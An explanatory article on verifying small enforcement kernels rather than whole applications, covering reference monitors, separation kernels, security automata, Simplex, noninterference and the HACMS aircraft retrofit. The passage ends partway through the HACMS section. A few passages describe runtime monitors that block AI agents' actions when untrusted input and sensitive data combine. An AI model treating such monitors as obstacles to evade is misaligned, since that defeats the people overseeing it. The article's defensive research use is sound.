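# Verifying a small enforcement kernel instead of specifying a whole application

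## Why verify a small part instead of the whole

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software must do or must never do. Most large applications have no complete specification, and nobody is likely to write one. Engineers can instead build the system so that a small set of components, the enforcement kernel, upholds the most important property whatever the rest of the software does. They then specify and verify only those components. The rest of the software, called the remainder, has no full specification, and nobody trusts it to uphold that property. The idea came out of US military computer security in the early 1970s. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the verified operating-system kernel of that name now protects autonomous aircraft and runs in mass-produced electric cars.

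### An application that nobody can specify

A specification for a document viewer would have to cover the file formats, whose published standards are long. It would also have to cover files that older programs wrote incorrectly, because people still expect them to open. It would then have to settle matters of taste, such as which font to substitute for a missing one, how far a flick of the wheel should scroll, and whether a search should find a word that a hyphen splits across two lines. A team could write some of this down, but the specification might be nearly as long as the program and have its own mistakes, and the questions of taste would have no right answer.

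Even if the team wrote a two-thousand-page specification and the viewer matched it exactly, the viewer could still fail to do what people wanted. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of securing an autonomous helicopter against attack, defines formally verified software as software with a machine-checked proof that it behaves according to its specification. "Machine-checked" means that a computer program has checked every step of the proof and would have caught a mistake by the person who wrote it. Such a proof shows only that the code matches the specification. As Heiser points out, people's expectations of a specification are informal, so no proof can show that it has every property they wanted.

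Heiser also estimates that the effort grows quadratically with the size of the specification, so ten times the specification means roughly a hundred times the work. Splitting a specification of size n into k equal modules could in theory reduce the effort from n² to k(n/k)², which is n²/k. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. By the same rule, settling for a specification a hundredth as long should reduce the effort to about a ten-thousandth.

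### Choosing what must not fail

Users can tolerate a document viewer that displays an ugly font or even crashes, but not one that lets a malicious document take it over, overwrite their photos and send their tax return to a stranger. A viewer that changes no files and sends nothing over the network can't do this damage. Each of these two properties can be stated in one line, without referring to fonts or file formats.

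To get both properties, the designer runs the viewer in a compartment with no access of its own to the disk or the network. A small separate component opens the one file the user picked, passes its contents to the viewer, and gives the viewer a window to draw in. If that component and the compartment work correctly, both properties hold whatever the viewer does.

This arrangement applies a much older rule, which Saltzer and Schroeder named least privilege in their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The rule is that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The viewer needs only one file and one window, but an ordinary desktop system often gives it access to every file its user owns. Least privilege limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs anyone has to audit when there is a question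 about misuse.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why the protecting part has to be small. A mistake that opens an unwanted path to the data does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not look for such paths. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is practical only for a small and simple design. Saltzer and Schroeder add that preventing *all* unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the designer must show that the design counters every possible threat. An enforcement kernel makes this easier by limiting possible violations to known places.

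### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a given property to hold. Wagner's *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, a set of university course notes, defines a component as trusted if it can violate the security goal by misbehaving, and as trustworthy if people have good reason to rely on it. Engineers aim to have few trusted components and to make sure that those few are trustworthy.

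The trusted base depends on the property being verified. For the property that the viewer changes no files, the base includes the component that opens files, the operating-system kernel and the processor, but not the viewer. For the property that the page on the screen matches the file, the base includes the viewer, and the compartment does not help.

Good design can make the base much smaller. Wagner imagines an archive of government email from which nobody can later delete anything. If every official's computer keeps its own copies, the base includes all of those machines, their operating systems and their administrators. If each message is instead printed on a continuous roll of paper in a locked room, the base is only the printer and the room. Adding a ratchet that lets the paper move only one way removes the printer from the base too. Paper is hard to search, so Wagner ends with a dedicated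 server whose file system never overwrites a file. That base is bigger than a ratchet and a lock, but far smaller than the original.

In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) first describe the trusted computing base as the small part of a system that security depends on, and say that the much larger remainder can misbehave without affecting security. They then qualify this, because when an untrusted component fails, the system may refuse access it should have granted, although it will not grant access it should have refused. They call such a system fail-secure. For the owner of the document viewer, this means that a document may not open, but the files are safe.

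### Anderson's reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted to let users with different security clearances share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that studied the problem. The panel was worried about a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, and Anderson observed that even a failed attack would leave the security of the system unknown.

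The panel's answer was a component called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell holds the kinds of access that the subject has to the object: read, write, execute or none.

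Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea.

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter is worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If the designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

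Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, states the size requirement more strongly: small enough means capable of being proved correct.

The panel applied these tests to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware's bounds register, a simple reference monitor, kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with the bounds check switched off, so the check did not always happen. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have made the monitor 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to analyse. Attackers had also repeatedly broken into the operating system, so it was not tamperproof either. Anderson thought that a similar criticism applied to every other system on the market.

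Anderson stated at the outset that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, guards and locks protect the machine, communication lines are safe and the hardware works. The monitor's design also cannot ensure by itself that the monitor is always invoked, because that depends on the whole installation. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify a checkpoint for actions that AI agents propose, and they too rely on whoever deploys it to ensure that no action bypasses it.

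### Policy and mechanism

A reference monitor enforces a policy, which is the set of rules about which component may do what. The machinery that enforces the policy is called the mechanism, and the two can be kept separate. Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974), in *HYDRA*, a paper on an operating-system kernel for a multiprocessor at Carnegie Mellon University, credit Per Brinch Hansen with the case for separating them. "Protection is a mechanism; security is a policy," they wrote. Their kernel supplied the means of protecting any object and left the decisions to the designer of the system on top. They wanted flexibility, but the separation also helps with proof, because what somebody has proved about a kernel that contains no policy stays valid when the policy changes.

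Several later security kernels instead enforced a single military rule across the whole machine, which let information flow from less secret to more secret levels but never the other way. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) illustrates the problem with a print queue. The queue program has to read everyone's files, so it runs at the highest level of secrecy. It should delete a less secret file after printing it, but the kernel forbids this because deleting counts as writing to a lower level. Designers therefore exempted the queue program from the rule and called it a trusted process.

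Real systems needed many exemptions from the kernel's rules, so the exempted programs had to be verified as well as the kernel. No existing theory explained how to combine facts about those programs with facts about the kernel, and Rushby concluded that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove".

### Rushby's separation kernel

Rushby's solution was to start from a design in which each component has its own computer, with cables only between the computers that need to communicate. Much of the security then comes from the absence of other cables. The rest comes from a few computers with critical jobs, and engineers can specify each job separately, such as by writing a set of rules for a print server.

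Separate boxes are expensive, so Rushby proposed a separation kernel, which recreates the same arrangement on one processor. The kernel must give each component an environment indistinguishable from a separate machine, connected to the others only by the declared lines. The security policy stays in the critical components, which need no special privileges from the kernel.

Rushby's example is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" component handles the unencrypted side and a "black" component the network side, with an encryption unit between them. Red must also send black some unencrypted routing information, so a second line bypasses the encryption. Red might send private data down this bypass, and Rushby considered the red software too large and complex to verify. He therefore put a small program, a censor, on the bypass to check that everything passing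 through looks like legitimate protocol traffic. Because red itself remains unverified, the guarantee is limited. A fairly simple censor reduces the capacity for smuggling data to an acceptable level but does not eliminate it.

To prove that a kernel provides the declared communication lines and no others, Rushby's method begins by cutting those lines. In software, two components communicate through a shared object X, which one writes and the other reads. The method replaces X with two unconnected objects, X₁ for the sender and X₂ for the receiver. If the components are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

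Isolation itself comes down to six conditions. Write RED(s) for the part of the machine's state s that the red component can see, as if it had its own machine, and BLACK(s) likewise. Suppose the real machine performs an operation *op* on red's behalf, and *op*ᴿ is the matching operation on red's imaginary private machine. The first two conditions are:

RED(*op*(s)) = *op*ᴿ(RED(s))

BLACK(*op*(s)) = BLACK(s)

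Red sees exactly what it would have seen on its own machine, and black sees no change. The other four conditions extend this to input and output devices and to the choice of the next instruction. For instance, a device that does not belong to red may not change anything red can see. Earlier methods did not address interrupts, the signals devices use to break into a running program, although handling them is a large part of what such a kernel does.

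The kernel that Rushby used as his illustration, built at a British government laboratory, occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Its builders kept it small by banning devices from writing directly to memory and by letting each component run until it yielded the processor. A component that never yielded could halt the whole system, which the builders accepted as a reliability problem rather than a security problem.

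### What can the application do at worst?

An enforcement kernel lets the builder determine the worst an application can do without specifying the application or proving it correct. The builder needs a list of the channels that lead out of the compartment and a proof that there are no others. The compromised viewer can still show a false figure in a contract, freeze, or draw a fake password box in its own window, but it cannot touch the photo folder. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a helicopter that stayed safe to fly while attackers controlled its camera software in mid-flight.

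The false figure in the contract could still do real harm, and the kernel has no bearing on it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that close attention to protection mechanisms, above all to those that are logically impossible to defeat, can produce false confidence in the system as a whole. The guarantee is only as useful as the choice of properties, and that choice comes first in the builder's work. The development plan that Anderson recommended to the Air Force likewise began with a definition of the threat and a model of the secure system; only then would engineers design a kernel, implement it and join it to existing software. For a builder today the tasks run roughly as follows:

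1. Choose the properties whose loss would be unacceptable, and find out whether a boundary can enforce them.
2. Divide the system so that the remainder can reach protected things only through declared channels.
3. Prove that the parts stay apart, whether an operating-system kernel separates them or a sandbox such as WebAssembly, which confines a program to its own memory and to the outside functions that its host supplies.
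4. Check the data that crosses the boundary, since a malformed message can mislead a trusted component.
5. Write the policy, and build the component that applies it.
6. Work out what the remainder can still do with the channels it has, including in combination.
7. Establish by other means whatever the proofs take for granted, such as correct hardware.
8. Count how much code ended up in the trusted computing base and what the proofs cost, and decide whether the guarantee is worth the price.

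## Which requirements a boundary can enforce

Before choosing a property, a builder needs to know whether any enforcement kernel could uphold it. The guarantee has an exact form. Let K be the enforcement kernel, U whatever program takes the place of the remainder, and P the property:

For every program U, K combined with U satisfies P.

### Why U needs no specification

The builder proves one K, which has to work with any U loaded into the compartment. U can be the document viewer as its programmers intended it, the same viewer with all its bugs, or a program an attacker has put in its place. The claim covers all of these, so nobody has to know which one is running or describe what it does. The supplier can also release a new version of U without changing the proof.

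No proof could go through all programs one by one. But U can affect the protected things only by asking K to do something, so from K's side every program amounts to a sequence of requests. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's formal version of this idea:

P(α) for every α ∈ op*

Here op stands for any operation inside or outside the kernel, op* for the set of all sequences of such operations, and α for one such sequence. A common way to prove such a statement is by induction, showing that P holds when the system starts and that no single operation can make P false if it was true before. A kernel with twenty operations needs twenty inductive steps, however long U is.

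Ammann tried an enforcement kernel on a traffic-light controller. The source code of such a controller can exceed ten megabytes, because it has to handle traffic sensors, network messages and emergency vehicles. One required property is that when traffic from two directions would collide, at least one direction has a red light. Ammann's kernel keeps the record of every light and turns one green only after all the conflicting lights have been red for a set time. The rest of the controller can therefore request green lights in any order without breaking the rule. The kernel does not ensure that the controller does its job, however, so the controller can still leave every light red all day.

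To enforce a property, the kernel must control everything the property covers. A short circuit can light two conflicting green lamps without a command from the software, and a kernel inside the software cannot prevent that. Real traffic lights therefore have a separate hardware unit that monitors the lamps and forces them into a safe state. That unit applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds to every junction. If an engineer has specified four seconds of yellow and two of red for a dangerous turn, the hardware accepts a delay of five seconds, but the kernel rejects it because it has the engineer's figures. Ammann recommends using both the hardware unit and the kernel.

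In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) concluded that a kernel can guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. Faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should, pose a problem for this approach.

### Runs, safety and liveness

A run, or trace, is the sequence of states or actions a system goes through. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) represents a system as the set of runs it could produce. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property, because a complete record of one run is enough to tell whether that run obeys it.

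A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so after a finite number of steps, and no continuation of the run can repair the violation. Access control is a safety property because a program that has read a forbidden file cannot undo the read.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting a reply. No finite run can definitely violate such a property, because the run could always continue in a way that satisfies it. For example, a customer who has waited a year for a reply might still get one tomorrow.

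Every trace property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "each request gets exactly one reply" combines "never two replies", which is safety, and "eventually a reply", which is liveness. Adding a deadline turns the liveness part into a safety property, because "a reply within ten seconds" is definitely violated once ten seconds pass without a reply.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

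*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines mechanisms that watch a program's steps and can only stop the program when the next step would break the rules. These include reference monitors, firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems. Schneider proved that, with only these abilities, a mechanism can enforce only safety properties.

The monitor observes only one run, so its decision cannot depend on what the program might have done in another. It also has no information about the future, so it has to reject any run that breaks the rule so far, even if later steps could have fixed it. For example, if a program must close every file it opens, the run breaks the rule as soon as the program opens a file. Closing the file would fix this, but the program might end first, and the monitor would then have allowed a violation. Finally, the monitor has to reject a bad run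 after a finite number of steps, so it cannot enforce a rule that a run can break only by going on forever. A requirement that fits all these limits is a safety property.

Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who takes payment for a service. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but it cannot force delivery because the seller can still choose to do nothing.

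A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "No user waits more than ten seconds for the printer." It could detect a violation, but it cannot prevent one by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit were ten program steps, the monitor could enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

Schneider's result implies that several monitors working together enforce all of their rules at once, so a builder can split a complicated policy into simple ones. It also implies that a monitor can enforce a property by enforcing a stricter one, although it will then stop some harmless runs. In the extreme case, a rule that permits no actions enforces every safety property because the program never does anything.

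### A monitor with two states

Schneider describes such monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a rule for moving between them on each step of the program, and if the rule has no move for the next step, the monitor stops the program. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. A version for a single secret file needs two states, *unread* and *read*:

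- In *unread*, the monitor allows every step. Reading the secret file moves the automaton to *read*, and anything else leaves it in *unread*.
- In *read*, the monitor allows every step except a network send, for which there is no move. The automaton never returns to *unread*.

A short run goes like this:

| Next step of the program | State before | What the monitor does | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
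| Read the public price list | unread | allows it | unread |
| Send an order | unread | allows it | unread |
| Read the secret file | unread | allows it | read |
| Add two numbers | read | allows it | read |
| Send the word "hello" | read | stops the program | none |

The monitor needs one bit of memory and no information about the program's purpose. It stopped a message that may have been harmless, because it cannot determine whether "hello" encodes something in the file.

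For the rule to work, its definition of a send has to include every way a program can send messages. Schneider warns that there may be many, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". For instance, looking up a web address sends the address to another computer, and a program can hide text in it. The monitor also has to meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

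A rule that stops a program from sending anything after it reads a secret is too strict for many jobs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower rule for AI agents, which are language models that can call tools such as email. The paper treats the agent as a black box that may attempt anything. A monitor records which documents, messages and tool results may have influenced each action, directly or indirectly. It blocks an outgoing message only if both untrusted input and sensitive data may have influenced it, so an email based only on a public document goes through. Tracking these influences makes the trusted computing base larger, because the rule relies on the software that does it.

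### Holding actions back

Some monitors can do more than stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compared four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, and an insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions. An edit automaton can do all three, so it can replace one action with another.

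Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the property being enforced, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the property. Without transparency, a monitor could trivially enforce the property by discarding every action.

How much the extra powers help depends on whether the monitor may delay actions. If it must pass on each action of a good run before examining the next, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties on an unrestricted program. Suppose a run is bad so far but could still become good. The monitor has to change it immediately, in case the program stops there. If the program continues and the run becomes good, the monitor has altered a good run, which transparency forbids.

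Checking a program in advance can loosen this limit. If another tool has already ensured that the program closes all its files before every exit, even a monitor that can only stop the program can allow it to open a file. The guarantee then holds for every U that went through the tool, and the tool becomes part of the trusted computing base.

If the monitor may delay actions, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs. It holds the program's actions back until the run so far obeys the property, then releases them together. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where everyone who takes apples must pay for them. When a customer pays first, the monitor holds the payment until the customer takes the same number of apples, then releases both. If the customer takes apples and does not pay straight away, the monitor cannot force payment, but it issues a warning and cancels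 the transaction so that no apples leave without payment.

Delaying an action works better for payments than for most other actions. A program that asks to read a file usually cannot continue until it has the contents, so the monitor cannot wait to see what the program does next. Ligatti and colleagues also point out that a monitor cannot insert an action that needs a password it does not have, or meet a deadline that leaves too little time for its work.

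### A simple controller in reserve

Stopping the software or delaying its commands could crash an aircraft, so the Simplex architecture keeps a second controller ready to take over. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes a system with a complex controller that performs well but cannot be verified, and a simple, verified controller. Before a command from the complex controller takes effect, a monitor checks whether the resulting state would stay within the stability margin, and rejects the command if it might lead to instability.

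The monitor needs only a description of the states from which the simple controller can keep the aircraft stable. It does not have to decide whether a command is the best one or even a sensible one. If the aircraft starts in one of these states, every command the monitor accepts keeps it within them, and the simple controller takes over when a command would not. This holds for every unverified part U. In one of Sha's examples, U is a hospital patient who presses a button for more painkiller, and the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

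Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Simplex can also enforce some requirements that a stopping monitor cannot. A drone's motors may need a new command every few milliseconds, and a monitor cannot delay that deadline when the complex controller hangs. The simple controller can supply the command itself. This works only if the simple controller gets its processor time on schedule and the complex software cannot corrupt it, and Sha lists both conditions among the things to verify. The drone then flies at least as well as the simple controller can fly it, though it may never reach its destination.

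The method needs a good enough backup controller, and sometimes the only good candidates are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. Designers can then use, for example, a neural network as the backup.

### Noninterference compares runs

A builder may want a stronger promise than "no sends after reading the secret": that the secret makes no difference at all to what an outsider observes. This requirement is called noninterference. In general, one component's actions must make no difference to what another can observe, except through permitted channels. Clarkson and Schneider give a version for a system with secret and public users and no permitted channel between them:

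For every run t of the system, there is a run t′ of the same system with no secret inputs and the same public events as t.

In other words, if someone removed all the secret inputs, the public users would notice nothing.

A monitor cannot tell from a single run whether a program leaks a secret. Suppose two programs each receive a secret bit and show a digit on a public screen. The first always shows 0, and the second shows the secret bit. If the secret is 0, both programs produce the same run, with input 0 and output 0. Only the second program leaks the secret, but a monitor watching this run cannot tell which program it is. A run with input 1 and output 1 does not help either, because a harmless program that always shows 1 would also produce it. The leak is the difference between what the second program shows for 0 and what it shows for 1.

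Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. One example is an average response time below one second across all runs, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also includes requirements about knowledge and robustness.

Hyperproperties also complicate proofs. Engineers often prove a program correct by refinement, which means showing that the specification allows everything the program can do. Clarkson and Schneider describe a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely each time. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the specification meets the requirement that they not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit does only what the specification allows, but it leaks the secret.

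A boundary can still enforce noninterference, though not by checking individual runs for it as they happen. One way is to enforce a stricter safety property, as the two-state monitor does when it forbids all sends. Another is to prove that the kernel has no channel through which a secret could leak, whatever programs run on it. Rushby's separation conditions serve this purpose, and researchers have since proved noninterference for the seL4 kernel.

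### Why a monitor cannot supply the missing specification

"Every output is right for its input" is formally a safety property. If a contract has the figure 10,000 and the viewer shows 1,000, the violation occurs at a definite moment and no later page undoes it. Schneider's theorem therefore does not rule out a monitor that holds back each page, checks it against the file and shows it only if it is right.

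To make that check, the monitor needs a computable relation R(input, output), and somebody has to write R. For the document viewer, R is the specification that nobody could write. Edit automata don't remove this problem, because the result that they can enforce any property of finite runs assumes a computable test for whether a run obeys the property.

Because the guarantee holds for every U, nobody has to describe U, but somebody still has to describe P. "The viewer sends nothing over the network" is short because it does not depend on what the viewer is for. If P is about the quality of U's work, P contains the specification of U, and moving that specification into the monitor does not make it any smaller.

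Like any specification, P may also differ from what people wanted. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy faithfully represents the user's intentions, and their guarantee does not cover the result if the policy permits an unsafe action. Wu and colleagues likewise say that their checkpoint does not guarantee that the human's intent is correct, that the evidence is true or that the outcome is correct.

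### When checking is easier than computing

R can be short even when the program that computes the output is long. A sorted list is right if its items are in order and are the same items that went in. Sha uses this to build a sorting system around a fast, unverified program. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. Afterwards the component checks the order in one pass. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the items instead. The system sorts correctly whatever U is, and Sha notes that U could even be a person sorting by hand.

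Satisfiability solvers are a more useful case. A solver receives a logical formula and looks for a way of making each variable true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use solvers to check chip designs and plan schedules, and the programs are intricate because they may have to search a huge number of combinations. Take this formula:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

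If the solver returns "x true, y false, z true", a checker substitutes these values into the formula and confirms that each of the three brackets is true. This takes one pass through the formula and requires no information about how the solver found the values.

If the solver reports that no solution exists, the checker needs a certificate, which is a list of small logical steps ending in a contradiction. The checker confirms each step by a fixed rule. For the formula "(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x)", the first two brackets imply x, whether y is true or false, and the third contradicts that. A certificate can be far longer than the formula and take a long time to check, but the checker can still be a small program with a short specification.

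A correct checker rejects any wrong answer from a faulty solver, though the solver may still fail to give an answer. The checker cannot determine whether the formula correctly describes the chip or the schedule.

### Sorting eight requirements

A builder can sort a list of requirements by asking four questions about each.

1. Can one run break the requirement by itself? If it takes a comparison of runs, the builder needs isolation or a stricter rule.
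2. Is there a moment when the violation becomes definite? If not, the builder can set a deadline and look for a component able to meet it.
3. Does the kernel control everything the requirement mentions, and can it act before the harm is done?
4. Can somebody write the test for a violation without specifying the application?

The table applies them to a delivery drone and a payment system.

| Requirement | What decides the matter | What can enforce it |
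|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside the permitted area. | A violation is definite, but wind also moves the drone. | A monitor with a safety margin and a simple controller in reserve |
| The motors get a usable command every 10 milliseconds. | Stopping the software does not stop the clock. | A reserve controller with guaranteed processor time |
| The drone eventually comes home. | No moment of failure is definite. | Nothing as it stands; a reserve controller can turn back at a set battery level |
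| The planned route avoids every listed no-fly zone. | Checking a route is easier than planning one. | A route checker |
| No payment above 10,000 euros leaves without a second approval. | The test is one line, and the kernel releases the payments. | A monitor that blocks the payment |
| Card numbers make no difference to what the advertising software observes. | Only a comparison of runs can show a leak. | Isolation |
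| The buyer's money and the seller's licence key change hands together. | The kernel can hold both back. | An edit automaton |
| The fraud detector flags the right customers. | Nobody can write down who the right customers are. | Nothing |

The drone's battery rule is weaker than the original requirement because the reserve controller may face an unexpected headwind. But the rule is specific enough for an engineer to build and test.

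The fraud detector has no such substitute, because any rule precise enough to check its flags would itself be a fraud detector. The bank can still limit the effect of the flags, for example by letting the software freeze at most fifty accounts an hour unless a person approves more. A monitor can enforce this limit with a counter and a clock, but all fifty frozen accounts may still belong to honest customers.

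## Dividing the system: the HACMS aircraft

After choosing properties that a boundary can enforce, a builder must decide which code goes on each side of it. Engineers did this for two real aircraft in the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. DARPA hired professional attackers, known as the Red Team, to test the results.

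HACMS focused on remote attacks. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain that a remote attacker can strike many vehicles at once over a wide area, whereas physical attacks on that scale need more resources. The researchers assumed that attackers know the whole design, including the source code, but cannot touch the vehicle. They also assumed that the hardware works correctly. Later tests added attacks by malicious software already on board, which a maintenance worker or supplier might have installed.

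### Two aircraft with two computers each

The first aircraft was a small commercial quadcopter with open-source software, which every researcher in the programme could study. The second was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter 32 feet long that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Its software was not open to everyone, so the researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

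The helicopter has a flight computer, which reads the sensors and controls the flight, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and manages the camera. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that, at the start, the mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux and the flight computer ran 20,000 lines of C in a loop that repeated 50 times a second. The quadcopter got a second computer partway through the programme so that it would resemble the helicopter.

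Having two computers did not protect the original helicopter. The mission computer sends commands to the flight computer, so an attacker who controls the first can use it to reach the second. The mission software was also a single large application, so a flaw in any part exposed the rest. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, Boeing's engineers were confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber attack. The Red Team broke in within an hour, through configuration and memory errors in third-party components, and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

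The quadcopter was no harder to attack. The Red Team connected to it in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, because the manufacturer had probably cared more about making sure somebody could always control it than about keeping strangers out.

### What the mission computer must guarantee

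Cofer and colleagues began with two assumptions about what software could achieve. The first was that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. They thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate operator may do with a military aircraft. The software therefore checks where a command came from and whether it is well formed, but not whether it is wise. They saw no straightforward remedy for an attacker taking over an authorised user's identity.

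The second assumption was that attackers can always jam the radio or flood the receiver with messages, because nobody can stop them from transmitting. No software can then guarantee that a command arrives, but the team could still require the aircraft to reject every unauthorised command and to follow a set procedure when it loses contact with the ground.

For the quadcopter's mission computer, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists four properties:

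1. It sends the flight computer only commands from the ground station that it has correctly authenticated.
2. It does not leak its cryptographic keys.
3. It sends the flight computer no additional messages.
4. Untrusted payload software, such as the camera's, cannot influence how the vehicle flies.

None of the four properties depends on how the camera software recognises objects, so nobody has to specify that. The first and third are safety properties, because a single forbidden message violates either one. The fourth is closer to noninterference, because it requires the flight to be the same whatever the camera software does, so it needs isolation.

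The designers assumed that the camera, its drivers and the older payload software might already be under an attacker's control, and they trusted no outside communication. They also assumed that the cryptography was strong and correctly implemented, and that nobody could guess the keys. The second property depends on this assumption because an attacker can collect any number of encrypted messages from the aircraft, each made with a key.

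### How the layout gives the four properties

The design divides the mission computer's software into four main components:

- The radio component sends and receives raw messages.
- The cryptography component holds the keys. It decrypts and authenticates what arrives by radio and passes on the authorised commands.
- The bus component operates the cable to the flight computer, a standard type of vehicle network called a CAN bus.
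- A virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a whole computer, runs Linux with the camera software, its drivers and the Wi-Fi link.

The cryptography component has a channel to each of the other three, and those three have no channels to one another. The seL4 kernel enforces this layout. The four properties then follow if the cryptography component works correctly:

1. *Only authenticated commands.* A command from the ground can reach the bus component only through the cryptography component, which discards anything that fails authentication. An attacker who controls the radio component can invent or alter messages but cannot make them pass the check.
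2. *No leaked keys.* No other component can read the memory that holds the keys. The channel to the virtual machine carries messages and gives no access to memory.
3. *No additional messages.* The cryptography component is the only one with a channel to the bus component, and it forwards only authorised commands.
4. *No influence from the payload.* The camera software can reach the rest of the system only by sending messages to the cryptography component, which treats them as image data for the ground station.

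The whole Linux system, including its drivers and camera software, is outside the trusted computing base for these properties. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* counts only the cryptography component as trusted, apart from the kernel and the layout. By the usual definition, the bus component also belongs in the base for the third property, since a bug could make it send a message of its own. Such a bug would be hard for an attacker to trigger, because data from the radio or the camera can reach the bus component only through the cryptography component.

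### Step 1: the whole system in one virtual machine

Boeing could not redesign the helicopter's software from scratch, because the aircraft had been flying autonomously for years. Its engineers instead changed the mission computer in stages, a method the programme called a seismic retrofit, after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a simplified version with four steps.

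In the first step, the engineers put the existing software, including Linux, into a single virtual machine on top of seL4. A program called a virtual machine monitor simulates the hardware. The kernel confines both the monitor and its Linux guest, so if the monitor fails, the guest fails too, but anything outside keeps running.

Some devices can write directly to memory, so software in the virtual machine could use one to reach outside its compartment. Rushby's example kernel banned such devices. Modern machines have a hardware unit, the IOMMU, that limits which parts of memory each device can reach.

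This step adds no security or reliability by itself. The camera software still shares one Linux system with the software that sends commands to the flight computer, so an attacker who breaks into the camera software can still take over the command software. The kernel can't block the channel to the flight computer, because the aircraft needs it to fly. The step does give the engineers a working aircraft on a foundation that lets them add more compartments.

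### Step 2: several virtual machines

The engineers then split the software into separate compartments. In the simplified example, one virtual machine handles communication with the ground station and another handles navigation by camera. A third component, which runs without Linux, gives both access to the network.

This step protects the parts from one another. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, describes an attack on the original helicopter through the USB port used to record flight data. A virus entered the data-logging software, spread to the camera software and made the camera fold away. The camera was guiding the helicopter, so the crew had to abandon the mission. After the retrofit, the data logger and the camera each had a separate compartment with its own copy of Linux, and the same virus could not spread beyond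 the data logger.

The compartments still have to exchange some data, and an attacker could try to exploit any channel between them. The engineers therefore kept each channel as narrow as they could. They also had to choose how finely to divide the software. Smaller compartments contain an attack better, but they take more work to build and spend more time passing messages. The software's existing structure usually suggests where to divide it, though engineers may have to redesign parts that are too entangled to separate.

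### Step 3: native components

After the second step, the software that handles commands from the ground still ran on a full copy of Linux. A flaw in Linux could give an attacker control of the flight, so it remained in the trusted computing base for the most important property.

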